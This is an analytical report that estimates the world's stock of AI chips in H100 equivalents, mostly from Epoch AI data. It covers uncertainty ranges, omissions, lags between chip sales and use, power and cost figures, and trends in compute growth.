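Nvidia's accounts make it plausible that the whole industry sold 4 million H100e between October and December 2025. Nvidia sold about 2.5 million in the quarter to October, and its revenue rose 19% in the next quarter. If its mix of chips and prices stayed the same, it sold about 2.9 million between October and December. The other four designers had sold about 1.3 million in the previous three months.

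The 2026 total has to be estimated from a growth rate. Epoch AI found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, using data that ran to the middle of 2026. Multiplying the June 2025 total of 12 million H100e by 2.6 gives about 31 million.

That also fits the companies' sales. If Nvidia's revenue is spread evenly over each quarter, it comes to about $169 billion for January to June 2026. At the late 2025 ratio of computing power to revenue, that revenue would correspond to 7.5 million H100e, and Google's TPUs would add more than 2 million. The total would have reached nearly 30 million before counting AMD, Amazon or Huawei.

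Epoch AI last updated its downloadable data on 24 November 2026. A total from a newer version should again stop at the last date with data for every designer.

### How the simulation produces a range

For Nvidia, AMD and Google, Epoch gets its intervals from a Monte Carlo simulation. For Nvidia's H100s in one quarter of 2023, it works roughly like this:

1. Draw a price at random from the plausible range, which for that year was $27,000 to $35,000.
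2. Draw the other uncertain inputs in the same way, such as the share of compute revenue that came from hardware.
3. Divide the resulting revenue by the price to get a number of chips.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and put the results in order.
5. Report the middle result as the estimate. The 90% interval runs from the result that 5% of the others fall below to the one that 5% exceed.

Epoch AI says most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 100,000 chips would have an interval of about 67,000 to 150,000. The intervals for Nvidia's largest rows are narrower. Epoch AI estimates that 541,000 B300s were sold between July and September 2025, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000, which is a factor of less than 1.2 in either direction.

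Amazon's rows have no intervals. Huawei's do, but Epoch AI calls them "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally.

### Why some errors cancel and others don't

Suppose four companies each sold about 1 million H100e, and each estimate could be wrong by 0.4 million in either direction for unrelated reasons. The total would be 1.6 million too high only if all four estimates were at the top of their ranges together, which is unlikely. Unrelated errors combine like this:

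combined error = √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.8 million

So the total of 4 million has an error of 20%, although each part has an error of 40%.

Now suppose one company sold 1 million H100e in each of four quarters, and the 0.4 million error in each count comes from the price, which the estimator assumes is the same all year. If that price is too low, the count is too high in every quarter. The errors add up to 1.6 million, so the error in the total is still 40%.

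The error in the world total therefore depends mostly on how correlated the rows' errors are. The next table applies three assumptions to the published intervals, starting from 16 million at the end of September 2025. It uses an assumed error of 0.2 million for Amazon.

| Assumption | Range for the total |
|---|---|
| Every row's error is unrelated to the others | 15.5–16.6 million |
| Each designer's rows are all wrong in the same direction, but designers' errors are unrelated | 14–18 million |
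| All rows are wrong in the same direction | 13–20 million |

The narrowest range greatly understates the uncertainty, because the same assumptions about prices and margins affect many quarters. For example, if Broadcom's margin on TPUs was 65% throughout instead of 57.5%, every TPU cost Google about 21% more than Epoch assumed, and the estimate of Google's computing power should be 0.5 million H100e lower.

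The middle range is the most reasonable of the three, though not exactly right. Some errors within one company offset each other, because revenue that Epoch wrongly assigns to one Nvidia chip is missing from another. Compared with Jensen Huang's figures, Epoch counted up to 300,000 too many Hopper chips and about 460,000 too few Blackwell chips. In H100e, the Hopper overcount cancels about a quarter of the Blackwell undercount. The remaining shortfall of about 0.9 million H100e suggests that the true total was nearer 17 million than 16 million.

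Errors can also be related across companies, because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's work for Nvidia's prices, the timing of Trainium2 deliveries and the number of Huawei chips. If SemiAnalysis tends to overestimate shipments, Epoch's figures for Amazon and Huawei could both be too high.

A simulation also can't correct wrong assumptions about which values are plausible. In a note on its January figures for Trainium2, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that total shipments were above 2 million, but Amazon then reported 1.4 million. The ranges above are therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, especially for chip designers that publish little.

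### What the total leaves out

**Other designers' chips.** The total leaves out AI chips from Microsoft, Meta, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks the omitted designers together have less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If the counted stock is 20 million H100e, their chips would add at most about 2.2 million.

The known programs look much smaller than that:

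- Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. Even if it had succeeded, they would have added about 1% to the total. Epoch AI doubts that it did, because Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025.
- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.
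- Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, about 1% of what Nvidia earned from data centers in a single quarter.
- Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has published little about them.

Epoch bases the 10% limit partly on limited research into these companies and partly on the supply of components. It also reasons that people in the industry would have heard of another designer as large as AMD. That seems fair for 2025, but these programs could grow.

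The total excludes gaming and professional graphics cards, which people also use to run small AI models. Data center products have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, so these cards are a much smaller business. Their revenue may understate their combined peak speed, because gaming cards are cheap, but they are far less suitable for large AI systems. Including them would raise the total without adding much capacity that a leading AI developer could use.

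The total leaves out chips sold before the data begin, which is 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the rest. Nvidia's earlier chips can't add much. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. Nvidia sold about 270,000 H100e in 2022, so if those sales multiplied that computing power by 2.3, its earlier chips came to only about 200,000 H100e.

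In Epoch AI's data, AMD, Amazon and Huawei account for 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, or about a fifth after the Trainium2 correction. This contradicts Epoch AI's statement that these designers, whose data start in 2024, made up less than 10% of production at the start of that year. But even if they had held a 25% share throughout 2022 and 2023, their missing chips would add only about 0.5 million H100e.

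Retired chips, by contrast, inflate the total, because it still includes chips that have failed or that their owners have unplugged. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at 3 to 6 years, but says elsewhere that the exact figure is controversial.

A chip can stop being worth running before it breaks, because its owner may want the space and electricity for a newer chip that does more work. When computing power is scarce, though, an old chip can still earn more than it costs to run. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026, which gives owners a reason to keep old chips longer.

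The dispute over chip lifetimes hardly affects the 2025 total, because so many of the chips were new. If every chip lasted exactly three years, only those sold in 2022 or earlier would be out of use by the end of 2025. Those in the data add up to 0.28 million H100e, or 1.4% of 20 million. Even removing every chip sold before 2024 would lower the total by only 8%. Lifetimes will matter more if sales growth slows, because old chips will then be a larger share of the stock.

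Together, the omissions probably make the total slightly too low. In the most extreme case, the missing designers and early chips could add more than 10%, while retirements had probably removed only a few percent by the end of 2025.

### Checking the count against the supply of parts

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which only a few companies supply. Those companies' output limits how many AI chips can exist, so it provides a check on the sales estimates.

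Epoch AI calculates how much memory and packaging the Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in its database would have needed. It counts the parts as used about eight weeks before each chip's sale, to allow for manufacturing, and includes parts in chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then subtracts these amounts from the estimated world supply. In 10,000 simulation runs for 2025, the chips almost never needed more packaging than the estimated supply, but they needed more memory than the estimated supply in about 5% of runs.

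So the chip counts are physically possible. But this check can only reveal an estimate that is too high, since leftover parts may have gone to other designers or into storage. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the memory supply was left over, which Epoch AI connects with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US export controls.

The check can also miss a large error in one company's figures. The original estimate overcounted Trainium2s for 2025 by about 900,000. A Trainium2 has about a third as much memory as a B300, so the extra chips would have needed only about as much memory as 300,000 B300s.

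Packaging data can be more useful for a single designer, as with Morgan Stanley's forecast for Trainium2.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also starts from production. It multiplies the total area of AI chips produced by their average performance per unit of area. For 2025, the equivalent of 9 million H100-sized chips, averaging 1.22 times the H100's performance, comes to about 11 million H100e and brings the available stock to 18 million. This is close to Epoch's 20 million but only weakly confirms it, because the 18 million is a forecast rather than a count and uses total processing performance, which counts the B300 for more than Epoch's unit does.

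### Why a count of clusters can't replace the sales data

Another approach is to find the computers themselves. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 AI computing clusters from 2019 to early 2025. They included only clusters with at least 1% of the performance of the leading cluster at the time. By March 2025, the leading cluster had 200,000 chips, so the minimum was roughly 2,000 H100e.

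Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Many clusters were missing because their owners publish little, and Google's TPUs were especially hard to find. The data are useful for studying individual clusters, but estimating a world total from them would mean multiplying by 5 to 10, so the highest plausible total would be twice the lowest.

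The cluster data also can't provide an independent check on the sales data. The 10% to 20% figure came from comparing the clusters with estimates of chip production and sales, so using it to calculate world sales would be circular.

Some press reports have confused the two datasets. Epoch's finding that computing capacity was doubling every seven months came from the chip sales data, which Epoch estimates cover more than 90% of the world's AI computing power. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Compute Is Doubling Every 7 Months* applies the other dataset's 10% to 20% coverage to that finding, and a news brief on the same site repeats the mistake in its headline.

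The mistake matters to anyone correcting the total. If 20 million H100e were only 10% to 20% of the world's stock, the true figure would be 100 million to 200 million. Nvidia couldn't account for the difference, because the sales data already include all its revenue from AI computing products. Other designers would have had to sell at least 80 million uncounted H100e, about four times the database's total.

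## From chips sold to chips running, with their power and cost

Some of the 20 million H100 equivalents that designers had delivered by the end of 2025 were not running yet. They were with server makers, in trucks and warehouses, or in data centers that were unfinished or had too little electricity.

### Between the sale and the first job

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom record revenue when they deliver hardware, and Epoch uses that revenue to date most chips. The customer is often a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, which must build the chip into a server and ship it. The data center operator then installs the server and connects it to power, cooling and the network. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists assembly and installation as the two main sources of delay, but says there is little detailed evidence on how long they take.

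The best figures come from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Both figures start when the hardware reaches CoreWeave, so they exclude any time at the server maker.

A new generation of chips can take longer to get running. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI knew of no similar problem with the GB300.

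### How many chips were running at the end of 2025

Epoch AI adjusts for the delay by looking back in time. If every chip takes one quarter to start work, the computing power running at the end of December equals the total sold by the end of September:

| Assumed delay | H100e running at the end of 2025 | Share of H100e sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 100% |
| Half a quarter | about 18 million | 90% |
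| One quarter | about 16 million | 80% |
| Two quarters | about 12 million | 60% |

The half-quarter row interpolates between Epoch's figures. Epoch's later model of AI developers uses a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter in the middle. That fits CoreWeave's figures for late 2025 if server assembly took a month or two. Two quarters seems more plausible for the first half of 2025, when the GB200 racks were overheating.

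The share of chips running depends on how fast a company's stock of chips grows as well as on the delay. Epoch AI assumes the same range of delays for Google and Meta, but estimates that 69% of Google's computing power was in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 74% of Meta's. The main reason is that Google's stock of chips grew about 3.7-fold during the year and Meta's about 2.8-fold, so a larger share of Google's chips was new.

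The same adjustment works for other dates. If global AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year to reach 31 million H100e in mid-2026, about 24 million were running with a delay of one quarter, or 19 million with a delay of two.

Assuming the same delay for every chip tends to underestimate how much compute is running. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. Suppose the stock triples during that year, from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e. Applying the typical delay of one year gives 6.7 million running, but the true figure is about 11 million because a third of the newest chips are already running. Using the average delay of eight months still gives only 9.6 million.

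Counting working data centers avoids having to assume a delay between a chip's sale and its use. Epoch AI's database of sites, built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites in September 2026, according to *AI data centers*. That coverage is too small to replace the sales-based estimate, but the database can show whether particular large sites are running late.

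### Idle chips in 2026

In October 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was storing new Nvidia racks in warehouses because some of its data centers had space for them but not enough power. According to Sunil's *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (2026), internal emails from August projected about $5 billion of GB300 racks that month and another $3 billion every month "for the foreseeable future". One team had no clear forecast of when the racks would reach a data center. Amazon called the storage "best business practice", according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026).

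Epoch AI collected price estimates of roughly $3 million to $4 million per GB300 rack. At those prices, the deliveries projected for August through October come to 2,750 to 3,670 racks, or 500,000 to 670,000 H100e. Even if Amazon had left all of them idle, they would make up only about 2% of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-year. The idle share was probably smaller, because the emails give expected deliveries rather than the number of racks in storage.

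A change in how Amazon buys equipment makes the gap between chips sold and chips running look slightly larger than it is. Amazon used to pay only once a rack was in a data center, so its suppliers financed the equipment until then. Now it takes ownership earlier. If Nvidia had already booked the sale to a server maker, the rack waits just as long as before, but Amazon owns it for more of that time.

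The shortage of power is the more serious problem. By Epoch's figures, a GB300 rack and its share of other computing equipment need about 160 kilowatts. Each month's $3 billion of racks would therefore need 120 to 160 megawatts of new capacity, not counting cooling, and that capacity can take years to arrive. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers in Nvidia's Hometown Stand Empty Awaiting Power* (2025) describes a site in Santa Clara, California, that was still an empty shell six years after the developer applied to build it.

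Weak demand doesn't explain the idle chips. 龙 reports in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* that a B200 rented for $6.01 an hour in October, about 40% above January's low. At that price, the owner of an idle B200 forgoes about $144 of revenue a day.

Sources agree less about how widespread the delays are. Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that Morgan Stanley's analysts think the industry is making more chips than it has places to put. They expect US data centers to have about a third less power through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need. The shortfall could be smaller if buyers respond by ordering fewer chips. SemiAnalysis confirmed delays at several sites, including some that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave, but found other CoreWeave sites on schedule.

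Epoch AI argues that customers would eventually stop buying chips they can't install, so healthy sales are evidence against severe recent delays. But Epoch also acknowledges that customers may stockpile chips for a while to secure supply, and Amazon seems to have done so. Nvidia's sales growth through October 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a growing backlog of uninstalled chips. Nvidia lists shortages of land, power and buildings as a risk to its results, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*.

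A shortage of electricity could also lead owners to retire working chips. The research firm BloombergNEF suggests that owners replace older chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's latest models. Based on Epoch's server figures, replacing H100s with GB300s would provide about two-thirds more 8-bit computing power for the same electricity.

### From chips to gigawatts

Epoch's power estimate starts with thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most power a chip can draw continuously. For example, a million GB200 chips at 1,200 watts each can draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW). Epoch added up every chip model this way to get its January 2026 figure of over 10 GW.

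Chips need other equipment to work, and that equipment needs power too. Epoch AI says in its FAQ that a data center draws roughly twice the TDP of its chips. For a separate estimate, Epoch AI multiplied by 2.5, based on a data center full of GB200 racks. The power needed per chip shows where the extra electricity goes:

| Power per chip | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone (TDP) | 700 W | 1,200 W |
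| With its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With networking and other computing equipment | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| Whole facility at 2 × TDP | 1,400 W | 2,400 W |
| Whole facility at 2.5 × TDP | 1,750 W | 3,000 W |

The factor of 2 is too low for H100s because it gives a whole facility less power than its computing equipment needs, even before cooling. For GB200s, it gives the facility about 15% more power than the computing equipment needs, which is possible in an efficient building. Since the 2025 stock included millions of H100s and H200s, 2.5 is the better choice.

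With that factor, Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW:

12 GW of chips × 2.5 = 30 GW

Multiplying the 12 GW by 2 instead of 2.5 would give 24 GW rather than 30 GW. The 12 GW is higher than the launch figure partly because Epoch extrapolated Nvidia, Google and AMD sales to the end of December from their average growth since early 2024. If the 12 GW still included the 1.1 million Trainium2s that Epoch later removed, the 30 GW is at least 1 GW too high.

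### What the New York comparisons compare

Epoch has compared the power needs of AI chips with New York City and with New York State, but the two comparisons use different kinds of figures:

| Place | Figure for AI | Figure for the place |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | over 10 GW: chips alone, at maximum power | about 5 GW: average use |
| New York State | about 30 GW: whole facilities, at maximum power | about 31 GW: peak demand |

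The state comparison is sounder because it compares two maximums and includes the whole facility. The city comparison exaggerates AI's share by comparing a maximum with an average, but also understates it by leaving out servers and cooling. The Decoder repeated that the hardware requires roughly twice what New York City consumes, without mentioning either problem.

Neither comparison shows how much electricity AI chips used, because both include chips that were not yet running, and running chips don't always draw their maximum power. If 80% of the 30 GW was in operation and those facilities drew 70% of their maximum on average, average use would be about 17 GW, a little over three times New York City's. The 70% is illustrative, but any estimate of electricity use needs a figure for average draw.

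Two true statements in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) can seem contradictory if readers confuse capacity with use. One is that AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak, a figure closer to a global maximum. The other is that AI accounts for only a few percent of US electricity consumption over a year, which measures the energy used in one large country.

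The world total of 30 GW covers whole facilities, but Epoch AI notes that technology companies usually quote IT power, which includes chips, servers and networking but not cooling or losses in power delivery. Going by the H100 and GB200 figures above, 30 GW corresponds to 21 to 25 GW of IT power. A company's IT power should be divided by that smaller number, or its share of the world total will come out too low.

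### What the chips cost

The database multiplies the number of each chip by its average purchase price. Epoch AI uses the price that the final customer pays, not the cost of manufacturing, and gives no uncertainty range for the resulting totals. The revenue and prices behind the chip counts imply that buyers had spent roughly $290 billion by late 2025:

| Designer | Period | Spending on chips | H100e | Cost per H100e |
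|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | February 2022 – October 2025 | $256 billion | 11.4 million | $22,500 |
| Google | November 2023 – early November 2025 | $19 billion | 2.9 million | $6,600 |
| AMD | January 2024 – September 2025 | $9.6 billion | 1.0 million | $9,400 |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 2024 – 2025 | $5.6 billion | 0.9 million | $6,100 |

In the Nvidia row, 97% of the company's compute revenue is counted as hardware revenue. The table omits Huawei's chips, Amazon's older chips and the TPUs Google bought before November 2023, so the true total is somewhat higher.

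Nvidia received nearly 90% of this money but supplied about two-thirds of the computing power. Much of the difference comes from what each price includes. Nvidia's prices cover its design work and profit as well as manufacturing. The price Google pays for TPUs includes Broadcom's profit but not the cost of Google's engineers. The $4,000 per Trainium2 is likewise the cost to Amazon, which designed the chip.

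Epoch prices TPUs this way because Google designed them and was their only direct buyer, so they had no market price. The method is reasonable for measuring what Google paid but misleading as a measure of what the computing power was worth, since the same 2.9 million H100e would have cost about $65 billion at Nvidia's average price.

The totals leave out most of what a data center needs besides chips. They exclude networking equipment, for which Nvidia alone received about $46 billion from early 2022 to October 2025. Other suppliers sold networking equipment too. The totals also exclude buildings, cooling systems, transformers, generators and most other server parts, except those included in Nvidia's compute revenue.

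A new 1 GW site can support about 333,000 GB200 chips at 3,000 watts per chip, counting the whole facility's power use. Those chips cost around $12 billion at Epoch's middle price. Bryant puts the full cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at tens of billions of dollars.

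## Measuring how fast the total grows

Epoch AI published a doubling time for AI computing capacity of seven months in January 2026 and one of nine months in October. Both describe growth in the capacity that chip designers sell each quarter. Headlines often apply them to the cumulative stock, which can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI made this mistake more likely by introducing the January result as growth in "total available computing capacity", although it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales.

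### The stock and the new capacity

The stock is the sum of all past sales, so its growth depends on how much designers sell in a year compared with everything they sold before:

growth of the stock = 1 + (new capacity sold during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

The table shows an invented industry that sells 1 million H100e in its first year. Sales triple each year until year 4, double in years 5 and 6, and then stop growing.

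| Year | New capacity | Growth in new capacity | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | – | 1 million | – |
| 2 | 3 million | 3.0× | 4 million | 4.0× |
| 3 | 9 million | 3.0× | 13 million | 3.3× |
| 4 | 27 million | 3.0× | 40 million | 3.1× |
| 5 | 54 million | 2.0× | 94 million | 2.4× |
| 6 | 108 million | 2.0× | 202 million | 2.1× |
| 7 | 108 million | 1.0× | 310 million | 1.5× |

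The stock grows faster than sales at first because the count starts from zero. After a few years of steady growth, the two rates are almost the same. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows more gradually, so the stock still grows by half in year 7 even though sales don't grow.

Growth in the real stock seems to be slowing in this gradual way. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that it grew 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, while the capacity to run AI agents grew faster. If the capacity added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, the stock's growth should settle at about the same rate.

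### From yearly growth to a doubling time

If something grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For growth of 3.3 times a year, the formula gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.194, or 7.0 months. It also reproduces Epoch's other published doubling times:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time from the formula | Published doubling time |
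|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity since 2022 | 3.3× | 7.0 months | 7 months |
| Low end of the 90% interval | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 8 months |
| High end of the 90% interval | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 6 months |
| New capacity since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 9 months |
| New capacity in 2023 | about 6× | 4.6 months | – |

The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. If Epoch gives the yearly growth, it's better to start from that, because rounding the doubling time to whole months loses a lot of precision. A doubling time that rounds to seven months could mean growth by a factor of 3.0 to 3.6 a year, or 28 to 46 over three years.

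Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had also doubled every seven months since August 2024. This separate trend measures growth in the largest site, not in the world's total number of chips.

### The January result: 3.3 times a year since 2022

For the January result, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e sold in each quarter since the start of 2022. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by a constant percentage. The slope corresponds to growth by a factor of 3.3 per year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

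That interval reflects how far the quarters scatter around the line. It doesn't include errors in the sales estimates, though many of those wouldn't affect the growth rate. If Epoch's prices were 10% too high in every quarter, for example, its chip counts would all be too low by the same proportion. An error in timing, such as dating Google's switch to the TPU v6e too late, does affect the growth rate because it moves computing power from one quarter to another.

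The late January data show how uneven the growth was:

| July to September | Nvidia's new H100e | Growth on a year earlier | All new H100e in the data | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6× | 394,000 | 5.3× |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4× | 1,361,000 | 3.5× |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.9× | 3,892,000 | 2.9× |

The Nvidia columns show changes in the growth rate more reliably because the data cover Nvidia throughout. Some of the growth in the other columns appears only because the data for the other designers start later.

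Epoch AI thinks the missing data have little effect on the growth rate, and refitting the trend mostly supports this. A fit to every complete quarter through September 2025 gives growth of about 3.9 times a year with all five designers and 3.5 times with only Nvidia and Google. Both rates are within Epoch's interval.

Oddly, though, the refitted rate for all five designers is 3.9, much higher than Epoch's 3.3. One possible reason is that the data for the last quarter of 2025 included less than a month of Nvidia's sales. Treating that quarter as complete lowers the refitted rate to 3.4. Epoch doesn't explain how it handled partial quarters, and the revision in late January may also have contributed. But if Epoch's fit included the partial quarter, new capacity grew faster from 2022 to 2025 than Epoch reported.

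### The October result: 2.5 times a year since 2024

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) also measures the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, but from 2024 to about mid-2026. It finds growth of about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI contrasts this with roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

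Epoch's estimated doubling time rose from seven months in January to nine in October mostly because the October trend starts later, not because Epoch corrected its estimate. The January trend includes the surge of 2023, and the October trend leaves it out. Fitting only the quarters from January 2024 to September 2025 in the January data gives growth of 2.7 times a year, or a doubling time of a little over eight months.

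The January rate describes the whole period from 2022 to 2025, but the October rate is a better starting point for a forecast. The growth in 2023 came from a roughly fourfold jump in spending within nine months. Buyers started from a small base and are unlikely to repeat such a jump now that they spend so much more.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) assumed that the world's computing capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and included projections to 2032. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year instead, it would be about a sixth as large after six years.

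### Is growth still slowing?

Growth may also have slowed within the period since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe some evidence of this but say it isn't statistically significant. This means the quarterly figures vary enough that an apparent slowdown of this size could arise by chance even if the underlying growth rate were constant.

There are only about ten quarters of data, and growth from one quarter to the next has been very uneven, so a few unusually fast or slow quarters can raise or lower the estimated trend. In the January data, new capacity grew 43% in the first quarter of 2025, when Nvidia was rapidly increasing sales of the B200, and only 12% in the next. The first rate would mean fourfold growth if it continued for a year, and the second less than 1.6-fold.

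Bogaart and colleagues suggest that the slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations. Once most buyers have switched to a new generation, each dollar buys about as much computing power as in the previous quarter, so capacity grows only as fast as spending. Nvidia's switch from the B200 to the B300 even lowered 8-bit computing power per dollar by about 12%, so some of the apparent slowdown may come from measuring in H100e, which doesn't capture the B300's improvements.

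The October result contains no Rubin sales to offset this. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* reports that Nvidia has scheduled large volumes only for the end of the year. The data for late 2026 and early 2027 will be a much better test of whether growth has slowed. Those data will also depend more on the number format, since Rubin's gain over the B300 is much larger at 8 bits than at 16.

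### More spending and better chips

New capacity can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more computing power:

growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The measure is an average across all the chips sold in a quarter, so it rises when buyers switch to newer models. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

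Epoch used total processing performance for this estimate. Recalculating with the B300's 8-bit rate makes it possible to split the growth in H100e:

| Period | Spending on new chips | 8-bit computing power per dollar | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1× | 1.0× | 4.0× |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6× | 1.5× | 2.3× |

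The surge in computing power in 2023 came entirely from higher spending, which rose from $3.8 billion to $15.5 billion a quarter in nine months, in 2025 dollars. Computing power per dollar didn't improve over that period. By 2025, better chips contributed almost as much to growth as higher spending did. The estimate that spending grew 2.5 times in 2024 is slightly too high because the 2023 data doesn't include AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Leaving them out of the 2024 data too would lower it to about 2.2 times.

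From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, spending grew about 75% a year and 8-bit computing power per dollar grew about 50% a year. Multiplying 1.75 by 1.5 gives about 2.6, close to the October result of 2.5.

Average performance per dollar can also rise when buyers spend more on chips with low recorded prices, even if no chip improves. By Epoch's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 3.3 times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB200, partly because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its supplier and the GB200 at what Nvidia charges its customers. A shift in spending toward TPUs therefore shows up in the split as technical progress. This will matter more in the 2026 figures because TPU shipments jumped that year.

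Spending growth seems to have picked up again in 2026. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October, while spending on all AI chips grew 56% during 2025. The comparison is approximate because Nvidia's revenue also includes networking.

### What limits growth

More money does not immediately produce more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. The supply of logic dies, which do the computing, was not the main limit, so building more factories for them would have done little to increase the number of finished AI chips that year.

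Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect companies to build more than 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2024. Their strongest evidence is that just 40 campuses due in 2027 account for more than 24 gigawatts and are already at an advanced stage of construction, most of them more than half finished. They think memory and logic chips could overtake buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028.

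Some disagree with that forecast. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that companies would build only about 25 gigawatts, and Morgan Stanley's analysts expect data centers to have too little power for the chips the industry produces. Gerstner's guess looks too low unless delays are widespread. The 40 campuses alone would nearly reach his number, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say they are tracking hundreds of other sites.

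Even 50 gigawatts would not be enough to sustain the current trend if chips stopped improving. It could power GB200s totaling about 42 million H100e, at 3,000 watts per GB200 including cooling and other equipment. Designers sold roughly 13 million H100e in 2025, and annual sales would reach about 83 million in 2027 if they grew 2.5 times a year. Running all the chips sold in 2027 on 50 gigawatts would require about twice as much 8-bit computing power per watt as a GB200 provides.

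Money could also limit growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before the company pays for new buildings and equipment. Once capital spending exceeds it, the company has to cover the difference by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

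Spending could still keep growing, but investors would have to supply an increasing share of the money. In August, Epoch cited Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading AI developers. However, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the demand for capital to push up interest rates.

Buyers also have less room to move money from other equipment to AI chips. Epoch AI found in February 2026 that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Worldwide spending on AI chips grew about 16-fold from early 2023 to late 2025. Hyperscalers aren't the only buyers, but AI chips almost certainly took a growing share of their capital spending.

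Even a sharp change in sales growth would take time to affect the stock. The stock grew from about 12 million H100e in mid-2025 to 31 million in mid-2026, so designers sold about 19 million in between. The next table shows what different growth rates would mean for mid-2027:

| Growth in new capacity | New H100e in the year to mid-2027 | Stock in mid-2027 | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3×, the January rate | 63 million | 94 million | 3.0× |
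| 2.5×, the October rate | 48 million | 79 million | 2.5× |
| 1.75×, if spending grows 75% and chips don't improve | 33 million | 64 million | 2.1× |
| None | 19 million | 50 million | 1.6× |

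## Who owns the chips, who uses them and where they are

In 2026, Epoch AI released separate databases for who owns AI chips, who uses them and which country they are in. A share from one database can't be used to answer the other two questions. For example, Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium2 chips in New Carlisle, Indiana, so those chips count under Amazon by owner, Anthropic by user and the United States by country.

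A chip's owner and user can be in different countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Those chips belong in Singapore's total if counted by owner and in China's if counted by user.

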